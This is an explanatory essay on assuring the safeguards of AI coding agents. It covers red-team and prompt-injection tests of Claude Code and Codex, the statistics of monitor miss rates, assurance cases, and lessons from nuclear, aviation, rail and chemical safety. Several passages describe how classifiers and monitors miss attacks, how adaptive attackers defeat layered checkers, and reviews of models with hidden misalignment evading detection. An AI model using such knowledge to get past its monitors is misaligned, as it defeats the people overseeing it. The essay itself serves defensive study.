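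Apollo Research tested Claude Code's auto mode in a two-week pilot. Its report, *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), describes three methods: inserting failures of varying severity into records of real coding sessions, running fixed test collections such as MonitoringBench, and staging attacks that unfold during a session. The work raised the question of when a checker should intervene if, for example, an agent writes a harmful script and runs it an hour later. Blocking the agent from writing the script causes more false blocks, but waiting until it tries to run the script leaves fewer chances to stop the harm. Testers have to decide in advance whether letting the agent write the script counts as a miss.

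Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. A retest with the same attacks would have shown little, because Anthropic could have fixed those cases and no others. Apollo therefore used a second set that Anthropic had never had. Anthropic reports that the classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The drop in the miss rate from 12% to 7% combines both sets. If the classifier had also started at 12% on the unseen set, its new miss rate there would be

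0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% ≈ 7.8%

The repair probably generalised, but it also introduced some new misses. Designers should therefore rerun old attacks after every change, including those the checker used to catch. Anthropic warns that the 7% applies to synthetic attacks designed to defeat the classifier, not to ordinary use.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try prompt injections against complete coding agents. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios and ran each ten times on the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. An attack counted as successful if it would have led the agent to do something irreversible and harmful, such as leaking private data or committing financial fraud. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not show the scenarios to Anthropic.

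| Agent | Attack success without a checker | Attack success with its checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The first column shows results with layers removed. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack on their own, so the classifier had almost nothing to do and the test provides little evidence of how good it is. Without that column, the 0% would look like a strong result for auto mode.

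Codex's result is more informative about its protections. About 31% of the attacks that succeeded without them still succeeded with them (5.83 / 19.03), although Auto-review missed only 0.7% of injections in OpenAI's main test. The two tests used different attacks and model versions, and some harmful actions may never have reached the reviewer. The 31% also reflects the combined effect of the sandbox and the reviewer, because Codex's "Full Access" mode removes both.

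The comparison between companies is weaker evidence. Anthropic paid for the test, and both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that later that August, an outside tester used an attack that was not among the 72 scenarios and succeeded in 60–80% of a handful of runs against Opus 5 in auto mode.

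### How far the numbers reach

Part of the uncertainty in these results comes from the number of cases. The range of 9% to 30% around the classifier's 17% miss rate, for example, is so wide because the test had only 52 cases. To measure a rate near 17% to within 2 percentage points either way, a tester needs about

1.96² × 0.17 × 0.83 / 0.02² ≈ 1,355 cases

A test with no failures also leaves a range of possible rates. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

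(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

With 720 independent attempts, the limit for auto mode is about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent tests, because an agent that recognises a trick once will probably recognise it again. If all ten runs always had the same outcome, there would be only 72 independent tests and the limit would be about 4%. For anything in between, statisticians use an effective number of tests:

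effective number = 720 / (1 + 9ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. At a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 131 and the limit is about 2.3%. Testers can't estimate the correlation from this test, since every run had the same result. For a fixed number of runs, testers learn more from new scenarios than from repeating old ones.

Even the 4% limit applies only to attacks that resemble the 72 scenarios. A real attacker looks for whatever the test left out, as the later attack on Opus 5 illustrates. The National Academies describe a similar problem with self-driving cars. Engineers can test a car on unfamiliar objects they have held back, but they cannot check before deployment that the unfamiliar objects it meets later will be similar.

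### Why testing alone is not enough

The same formula gives the number of failure-free tests needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a failure rate is below a target:

| Target | Tests without a failure | Time at one test a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 5.7 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

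A single failure raises each number by more than half, to about 4,700 tests for a target of 1 in 1,000.

With 10,000 copies of a checker running at once, three billion one-minute tests would take about seven months. But nobody has three billion realistic, independent examples of dangerous actions with correct labels. If one label in a million were wrong, a test that allows no failures would contain 3,000 wrong labels. Bloomfield and Rushby add that testers must draw the cases at random from the conditions the system will meet in use, and that those conditions must stay the same afterwards, but an attacker can change them at will.

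Engineers therefore combine tests with other reasons for confidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They start with a top claim, such as a limit on how often the system causes harm, and break it into smaller claims. They support the smallest claims with evidence and explain in writing why these together justify the top claim, so critics can challenge a particular step.

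Engineers can predict more from the same tests if they also know the design. Suppose they have examined a system and are 95% confident that it contains no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that after n hours without a failure, a method called conservative Bayesian inference lets the engineers expect about another 10n failure-free hours, whereas testing alone gives even odds of another n.

Service data can then extend the argument. If a manufacturer expects its first few copies to run for a total of 100,000 hours in the first year, it needs about 10,000 hours of testing before launch. A year without failures then supports running a larger fleet in the second year. Early users face more uncertainty than later ones, so the initial risk has to be tolerable too. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the safety researcher Philip Koopman rejects this procedure when it rests only on tests and accumulated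 experience, but accepts it when engineers have good prior grounds for confidence. Engineers can have such grounds for a small sandbox, but for a language model they have to rely mostly on tests.

### A short assurance case for a coding agent

Suppose a company wants to use a coding agent on a machine that holds customer records. The company's top claim is that the agent will leak records less than once every 20 years on average, or 0.05 times a year. The sandbox denies all network access, and the checker cannot grant exceptions. The numbers are illustrative except for the checker's miss rate, which is the upper end of the 95% interval for Anthropic's larger test.

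| Step | Claim | Evidence | Role in the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records can leave the machine only over the network | Hazard analysis and an inspection of everything the agent can reach | If this is false, the calculation does not apply |
| 2 | The doer attempts at most 20 leaks a year | Service logs | Sets the number of demands |
| 3 | The checker misses at most 13% of them | Tests on dangerous commands | Reduces the risk, but not enough alone |
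| 4 | The sandbox has at most a 1% chance of containing a flaw | Verified code, a reviewed configuration and failed attempts to escape | Carries the claim |
| 5 | One shared cause defeats both on at most 1 attempt in 10,000 | Separate administrators, and tests with outages and wrong settings | Limits what the other steps can achieve |

Littlewood and Rushby's bound for a possibly perfect component combines the steps:

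leaks per year ≤ 20 × (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.13 × 0.01) ≈ 0.028

This is about one leak in 36 years, so the company meets its target. Changing one assumption at a time shows why the sandbox carries the claim:

| Change | Expected leaks per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.028 |
| No checker | 0.2 |
| No sandbox | 2.6 |
| The sandbox has a 5% chance of a flaw instead of 1% | 0.13 |
| The same 5% chance, but the checker misses half as many | 0.067 |

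In the last row, halving the checker's miss rate does not make up for the weaker sandbox. The company should therefore spend its next month of work on the evidence for step 4 before it buys a better checker.

The average of 0.028 combines two very different possibilities. If the sandbox is sound, there will be almost no leaks, but if it has a flaw that lets everything through, there could be 2.6 a year. A year of service helps to show which is true, because a sandbox with such a flaw would have only about a 7% chance of a year without a leak. A clean year would therefore reduce the 1% doubt to less than 0.1%, provided the company notices any leak that happens. A flaw that appears only in rare conditions could also cause no leaks for many years, which is why engineers use the conservative method in real cases.

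The company also has to watch step 2. If a new model or a wave of attacks raised the number of attempts from 20 to 200, the bound would rise to 0.28 leaks a year, even if neither the checker nor the sandbox changed.

### What standards ask for

Standards for vehicles and aircraft already require much of this reasoning. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, is built around a safety case. According to the National Academies, the manufacturer must support every safety claim with evidence and reasoning, and document its design decisions, risk assessments and tests.

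ASTM F3269, revised in 2021, directly addresses runtime assurance in aircraft. As in a Simplex design, designers can focus assurance work on the safety monitor, the switch and the simpler recovery function.

The second edition of ISO 26262 (2018), the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Engineers may split a requirement between two components, for example one developed under ordinary quality control and one that meets ASIL D in full. That split could suit an ordinary doer with a highly assured guard, but the engineers must show that the two are sufficiently independent. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for AI in vehicles, including how to manage training data and build an assurance argument for an AI component.

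The aircraft and road-vehicle standards do not cover coding agents. Developers of coding agents can still apply the main requirement of those standards, which is to justify the guard and its independence more rigorously than the component it guards.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a real argument of this kind on a much larger scale. The part on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, sets out eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have the strong covert capabilities they would need to do serious harm unnoticed. Others are that severe misalignment is unlikely to have escaped detection, and that safeguards such as monitoring, sandboxes and blocking classifiers would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic calls prevention only "somewhat likely" for a model with hidden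 misalignment in all settings. Another claim, that the company has considered the right threats, corresponds to step 1 in the coding agent's case.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

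The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

METR's reason for agreeing matters more to a designer than the agreement itself. In METR's view, the claim rests mainly on the models' limited capability, so each more capable model weakens the argument. An argument based on a verified sandbox holds up longer, although a more capable agent may be better at finding any flaw in the sandbox. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more non-public data, suggests that limited capability may soon no longer support the claim. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

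Evidence that a checker works can also become outdated. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system were weakening. A company should therefore reopen its assurance case when it replaces the doer, even if the checker stays the same. Apollo Research plans to repeat its attacks whenever a developer releases a new monitor or the risk from the guarded models rises.

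In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026), Xiaofei Zhao proposes automating part of this work. Each safety claim would be a machine-readable record with a measured value, the conditions of the test and a digital fingerprint of the exact component tested. Software would combine the records whenever a component changed and block a release that no longer met the company's policy.

The rules for combining records need as much care as the tests. In Zhao's example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote together, and the lower score serves as a cautious estimate for the combined system. For two checkers that catch 80% and 60% of dangerous actions, the same rule would give 60%. If either checker can veto an action, the pair catches at least 80%, so the rule is too pessimistic. If both must object, the pair may catch as little as 40%, and relying on the 60% estimate could lead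 to the approval of an unsafe release.

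## How nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and chemical plants compare

Engineers in older industries have spent decades combining protective components and deciding how much to rely on each one. Their methods differ partly because some systems are harder to stop safely than others. A reactor, for example, keeps producing heat long after it shuts down.

### Nuclear plants: control, limitation and shutdown

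In a nuclear plant, a control system handles normal operation. If a measurement drifts too far, a limitation system brings it back toward normal while the plant keeps running. If the measurement still reaches a fixed limit, a protection system shuts the reactor down by inserting the control rods. Emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, and Bloomfield and Rushby expect the limitation system to make them rarer.

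EDF's *General architecture of the Instrumentation and Control systems* (2012) describes this arrangement for a reactor design that EDF submitted to British regulators. The last column of the table gives the failure probability EDF claims for each system, either per demand or per year.

| System | Job | Technology | Claimed failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process automation | Runs the plant in normal conditions | Siemens computers | 1 in 10 |
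| Control and limitation | Controls the core and keeps it away from its limits | Areva computers | 1 in 100 |
| Protection | Shuts the reactor down | Areva computers | 1 in 10,000 |
| Safety automation | Provides a second way to shut down, and manages the plant after an accident | Siemens computers | 1 in 100 |
| Non-computerised safety system | Shuts the reactor down if all the computers fail | Simple electronic circuits without software | 1 in 1,000 |

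The protection system has four separate divisions, and the reactor shuts down when at least two of them demand it. If each division fails to respond with probability q, independently of the others, the vote fails when three or four divisions fail:

4q³(1 − q) + q⁴

If each division misses 1% of demands (q = 1%), the vote misses about 4 in a million. If each division also raises a false demand 1% of the time, the vote causes a needless shutdown about 6 times in 10,000. The plant can take one division out for repair and let the other three vote.

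These figures do not account for shared faults. All four divisions use the same computer platform, so one software fault could disable all four, and voting would not prevent this. The limitation system uses that platform too. EDF therefore plans for a failure of both limitation and protection, in which case the safety automation system, which runs on different computers, shuts the reactor down. EDF added the circuits without software because the computer systems alone could not meet the overall reliability target.

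In this design, when several systems need the same measurement, the one with the highest safety classification normally reads the sensor and passes the value to the others. For frequent faults, the protection system has its own group of sensors, and the two backups share a different group.

### Aircraft: paired computers and no safe state

An Airbus flight-control computer has two channels. According to *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, a command channel does the computer's job, such as moving a control surface, and a monitoring channel checks that the command channel works correctly. If their results differ by too much for too long, the computer disconnects itself, a veto that is safe only because another computer can take over.

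The aircraft has five such computers, and any one of them can run the control software, according to Birkbeck's *The Airbus Flight Control System Architecture*. Suppose each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures were independent, the chance of all five failing in that hour would be 1 in 100 billion billion. That figure isn't credible, because a design mistake could easily affect several computers at once.

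Airbus therefore makes the computers different from one another. The secondary computers run simpler software that performs only the critical functions, and different teams wrote the programs in different languages. Sommerville (2004), in *Software Engineering Case Studies*, adds that different companies designed and supplied the primary and secondary computers. Traverse (2003), an Airbus engineer, also lists the command and monitoring channels as dissimilar.

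The monitoring channel can detect when the computer departs from its specification, but not when the specification itself is flawed. If both channels had implemented the original rules for the 737 MAX's nose-down function, they would have agreed on every dangerous command.

### Railways: stopping by default

A railway interlocking controls which trains may enter which stretch of track. When a signaller requests a route, the interlocking checks that the track is clear, that no conflicting route is in use, and that the points are locked in the right position. The signal allows the train to proceed only if all three checks pass.

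Railways traditionally detect trains by passing a weak current through the rails, which holds a relay in its "clear" position. When a train's wheels short-circuit the current, the relay drops and the signal turns red. A broken wire or a power failure has the same effect. The system needs continuous evidence that the track is clear, so most faults stop trains instead of letting them through.

The design can still fail dangerously. Rust or crushed leaves can insulate the wheels from the rails, so an occupied track looks clear. At Clapham Junction in London in 1988, a loose wire left over from recent work fed current to a relay that should have lost power. The signal failed to turn red behind a stopped train, and 35 people died in the collision that followed.

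A red signal is also only an instruction to the driver, so many railways add automatic train protection, which applies the brakes if the driver ignores the signal. The interlocking can veto the signaller's commands, but the railway has no veto over the driver without this extra equipment.

### Chemical plants: credit for independent layers

Chemical engineers often assess their protection with layer-of-protection analysis. They estimate how often something starts a dangerous sequence, then multiply that frequency by the probability that each protective layer fails. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers defines an independent layer as one that can prevent the harm regardless of what started the sequence and what the other layers do.

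Suppose a control failure happens once in ten years, and three layers fail 1 in 10, 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 times. The accident rate is then

0.1 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 0.00001 per year

or one accident in 100,000 years. But if one of the 1-in-10 layers is an alarm that reads the sensor whose failure started the trouble, the alarm will fail too. It earns no credit, and the estimate becomes one accident in 10,000 years.

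Under further rules in teaching slides from Purdue University, each layer must reduce the risk at least tenfold, analysts may not count the operator twice, and training and routine maintenance don't count as layers. Training can make the initial mistake rarer, but analysts should include that benefit in their estimate of how often the mistake happens.

*Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) works through an example of a petrol tank overfilling, based on the 2005 explosion at Buncefield, a British fuel depot. Chambers estimates that an overfill has a 2.4% chance of causing such an explosion, because a large vapour cloud forms only in calm weather and must then ignite. The tank has a level alarm, regular checks by a second operator, and an automatic shut-off with its own sensor. When one of these safeguards is counted as protection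 in the calculation, it has a 1 in 10 chance of failing.

| What starts the overfill | Times per year | Does the alarm earn credit? | Explosions per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level gauge sticks or reads low | 0.014 | No, because it uses the same gauge | 3.3 |
| Staff connect the wrong tank | 0.25 | Yes | 6.0 |
| Staff miscalculate the free space | 0.25 | Yes | 6.0 |
| The ship delivers too much | 0.25 | Yes | 6.0 |
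| The inlet valve sticks open | 0.003 | No | 0.7 |
| All causes | 0.77 | | 21.9 |

The target is one explosion in 10 million years. To meet it when all the causes are added together, the tank needs another layer that fails no more than 1 time in 219. An analyst who looked only at the worst single cause would ask for a layer that fails no more than 1 time in 60, and explosions would then be 3.7 times as frequent as the target allows.

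The method's results are only as reliable as the judgement of the people applying it. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven studies that fuel companies had submitted to the British safety regulator. Most used some data that were unsuitable or highly uncertain. Some treated dependencies inconsistently, or split one human error into several steps and multiplied their probabilities as if the steps were independent, which can make the error look far too rare. Only one tested how much its result depended on an assumption.

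### Certifying a part before anyone builds the whole

A supplier often has to sell a safety component without knowing the machine it will go into. In modular certification, the supplier shows that the component is safe under stated assumptions about its surroundings. The integrator, who builds the complete system, must then show that those assumptions hold.

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996 because its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4 that was written for a limited range of horizontal speeds. Ariane 5 flew a different path and exceeded that range. The backup guidance unit ran the same software and failed in the same way just before the main one.

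ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, allows a supplier to develop a component "out of context" in this way. The table lists the standard's rules for splitting a safety requirement between two parts. ASIL D is the strictest grade, and QM means ordinary quality management with no special safety measures.

| Original requirement | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | D and QM, C and A, or B and B |
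| ASIL C | C and QM, or B and A |
| ASIL B | B and QM, or A and A |
| ASIL A | A and QM |

If A to D count as one to four points and QM as zero, the points of the two parts always add up to those of the original grade. The engineers must show that the two parts are independent, and they must integrate and test the combined system at the original grade.

By analogy, an unassured language model would count as QM, so a sandbox beside it would have to meet the whole requirement alone. Two QM parts together cannot meet even ASIL A. Adding a second unassured reviewer may therefore reduce harm, but it would earn a company no safety credit under these rules.

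A sandbox supplier can state its assumptions briefly, for example that the operating system is up to date, no shared folder leads outside the sandbox, and nobody has added network exceptions. The integrator can test all three whenever the sandbox starts. A language model is much harder to describe this way. The National Academies point out that training data effectively serve as the specification of a learned component, and that they never cover every possible input.

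Regulators have been cautious even with conventional software. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the US aviation authority certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but evaluates software only as part of a particular aircraft. They suggest asking which general claims about an AI model would help the people who build applications with it. For a checker, useful claims would include its miss rate on a named test set, the information it needs, and the exact model version the results apply to.

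### Where AI systems differ

| | Nuclear plants | Aircraft | Railways | Chemical plants | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the dangerous state clearly defined? | Yes, by limits on a few measurements | Partly; speed and angle have limits, but a bad command can stay within them | Yes, such as two trains on one section | Usually, by level, pressure or temperature | Often not, because it depends on what the user wanted |
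| Is there a safe state? | Shutdown, with continued cooling | Not in flight | Trains standing still | Usually, though some reactions need cooling | Often, but not halfway through a change |
| How simple is the checker? | Fixed limits and a vote | A second channel, roughly as complex as the first | Simple, well-tested logic | Often one sensor and one valve | A sandbox can be simple; a model reviewer is not |
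| How often do parts change? | Rarely, after a review | Occasionally, with new approval | Rarely | Occasionally, under change control | Often within months |
| Does an adversary adapt? | Seldom | Seldom | Seldom | Seldom, though attackers reached a Saudi plant's safety controllers in 2017 | Yes, through anything the agent reads |
| How much service data exists? | Decades, but few real emergencies | Very many flights, with systematic accident investigation | More than a century | Decades, of uneven quality | Many actions, but little history for each version |

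A reactor's protection system can work from a few outside measurements, without a detailed model of the core. Some limits on software agents can be checked in a similar way, such as a ban on network access or a cap on refunds, and for these a designer can follow nuclear and railway practice closely. The older fields offer much less help with judging what a user meant.

Self-driving cars fall in between, because their stopping distance is as measurable as a tank's level but the obstacles around them are not.

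### Practices that transfer

The rules chemical plants use to credit safeguards apply to AI systems almost unchanged. A safeguard must reduce risk at least tenfold to count as a layer. Claude Code's classifier missed 11% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's larger test, so it falls just short. Credit should also depend on the cause of the danger. A reviewer that reads web pages might earn credit against a user's vague request, but not against a prompt injection, because the same hostile page could mislead both the agent and the reviewer. Training the agent makes dangerous proposals rarer, so its benefit should be counted in the estimate of how often they occur, as the benefit of operator training is in a chemical plant.

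Software can also use the railway relay's default. The cloud agent's gateway could receive permissions that expire every few minutes, instead of a permanent password, and an independent program would renew them only after confirming that the safeguards are running. If the safeguards or that program crashed, the permissions would expire and the agent would lose access. The designer would still have to exempt changes that are dangerous to leave half finished.

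*The defence-in-depth concept*, a German government page, describes limitation systems, which return safety measurements to values at which normal operation may continue. Few AI agents have anything similar. Such a system might switch an agent to read-only access after several denials, or slow its deletions, before anyone had to stop the task.

Change control is worth copying too. EDF promises a diversity analysis before any change to the protection computers or the circuits without software, and rules out changes that would make the platforms too alike. A company whose doer and checker come from different suppliers could lose that difference without noticing if one supplier adopted the other's model.

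Airlines also have to report incidents, and investigators look into them without waiting for a crash. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps flying and some repairs are imperfect. Agent developers could share near misses in the same way, although once an attack is published, they may need to fix the vulnerability before others copy the attack.

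### Practices that do not transfer

Voting among identical channels works well against random hardware faults. Four copies of one language model would share nearly all their blind spots, so a two-out-of-four vote would add computing costs but little protection.

Comparing outputs is also harder for AI models than for flight-control channels. Two channels should produce nearly the same number, so a fixed threshold can separate small differences from faults. But coding models may write quite different commands that are both correct, and deciding whether the difference matters requires the kind of judgement the designer was trying to avoid.

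Failure rates are a less reliable guide to risk when someone is trying to cause the failure. A petrol tank's gauge sticks just as often whether or not an attacker knows that the alarm depends on it. But once an attacker finds a phrase that fools a reviewer, the reviewer's average miss rate no longer describes the risk. Multiplying the components' failure rates to estimate overall risk is therefore reasonable for an agent's unintentional mistakes, but much less reasonable for deliberate attacks.

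Certification is also too slow for software agents. If a review takes two years and the developer replaces the model every few months, the approval will always apply to an old model. Designers can reduce the problem by making the claims that need long review depend on parts that seldom change, such as the sandbox and the gateway.

### Perrow: more layers, more interactions

Some researchers argue that adding safety layers can make a system more dangerous. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow warned about systems that are both complex and so tightly coupled that a problem in one part spreads before anyone can intervene. A safety device is another part that can interact with the rest. Engineers added metal plates to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as a late safety measure. In 1966 a piece broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

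Perrow also observed that safety devices tempt people to run a system faster or in worse conditions. The same could happen with AI agents. If a reviewer halves the risk of each action but the system's owner then lets agents take three times as many actions, expected harm rises by half.

Defenders of layered protection answer that layers can loosen the coupling. German nuclear plants automate their safety systems so that operators don't have to act during the first 30 minutes of an accident, which gives them time to understand it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that any such mechanism has to reduce tight coupling and complexity, not add to them.

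The best-known evidence for layered safety is the containment building. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, but the containment held and little radiation escaped. Chernobyl had no comparable containment, and its 1986 accident contaminated much of Europe. The two accidents can't be compared directly, because Chernobyl's reactor also exploded and burned. But Three Mile Island shows that a passive outer layer can work after the active layers and their operators have failed.

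### Sagan: redundancy and complacency

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's ideas to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In one case, a US bomber circled near an early-warning radar base in Greenland so that its crew could report whether a loss of contact with the base meant an attack. In 1968 the bomber crashed close to the base with nuclear weapons aboard. If a bomb had detonated, the backup could have produced false evidence of an attack.

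Sagan later added that people work less carefully when they know someone else will check. If two reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous requests independently, together they miss 1%. If each relaxes and misses 32%, together they miss just over 10%, which is no better than one careful reviewer. Each added guard could also be a traitor. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 for each guard, the chance of at least one traitor among ten is about 1%. Similarly, every checker that holds a password gives an attacker another target.

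The usual reply is that people rarely relax enough to cancel the benefit of a safeguard. Seat belts are a good test, because some economists had predicted that belted drivers would take more risks. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that belt laws reduced traffic deaths, with no significant sign of more dangerous driving. But a driver who relaxes still risks injury, whereas a reviewer approving another team's request may risk very little. Sagan's warning therefore seems strongest for human approval. Adding an automatic rule doesn't make the existing rules less strict, though it might make their designer less careful.

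### Leveson: accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson objects in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that reliable parts do not make a safe system. The Mars Polar Lander was probably lost in 1999 because its software treated the jolt of its legs unfolding as a landing and cut the engines too early. A second computer running the same software would have cut them too. Because this could happen without any part failing, multiplying failure probabilities would not capture the risk.

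Defenders reply that a good last layer works whatever caused the danger. A reactor shuts down when its pressure passes a limit, whether a valve broke or every part worked as planned and the plan was bad. The Therac-20's interlocks stopped overdoses from a software fault that nobody had identified, and the ground-collision avoidance system on fighter jets works regardless of what the pilot has misunderstood. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar argument for cars, that many circumstances can lead to a crash but only a few responses, such as braking or swerving, are useful at the last second.

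This answers Leveson only where the layer can detect the danger. In tests by the American Automobile Association, which Bloomfield and Rushby also cite, automatic emergency brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. Leveson's hazard analysis can find such gaps and a physical limit can then cover them, so the two approaches are easier to combine than the dispute suggests.

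### One strong layer or several weak ones

The budget for protection is limited, so a new layer may take money from an old one. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that an intelligent adversary can study each weak layer and find a way through all of them, so it may be better to spend the money on one very secure layer. Extra components also make it easier to overlook a mistake in the safety argument.

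The commenter zeshen replied that safety engineers don't normally see this as a choice between many weak barriers and one strong one. They add barriers because even one that seems excellent can fail. OscarD answered that someone still has to decide how to divide the money.

Suppose a designer can use either three independent checkers that each miss 20% of dangerous actions or one barrier that misses 1%. Against random mistakes, the three checkers are slightly better, with a joint miss rate of 0.8%. But if an attacker can test each checker until it fails, their joint miss rate approaches 100%. The barrier is then better, provided its 1% is the chance that it contains any flaw, as with a simple sandbox.
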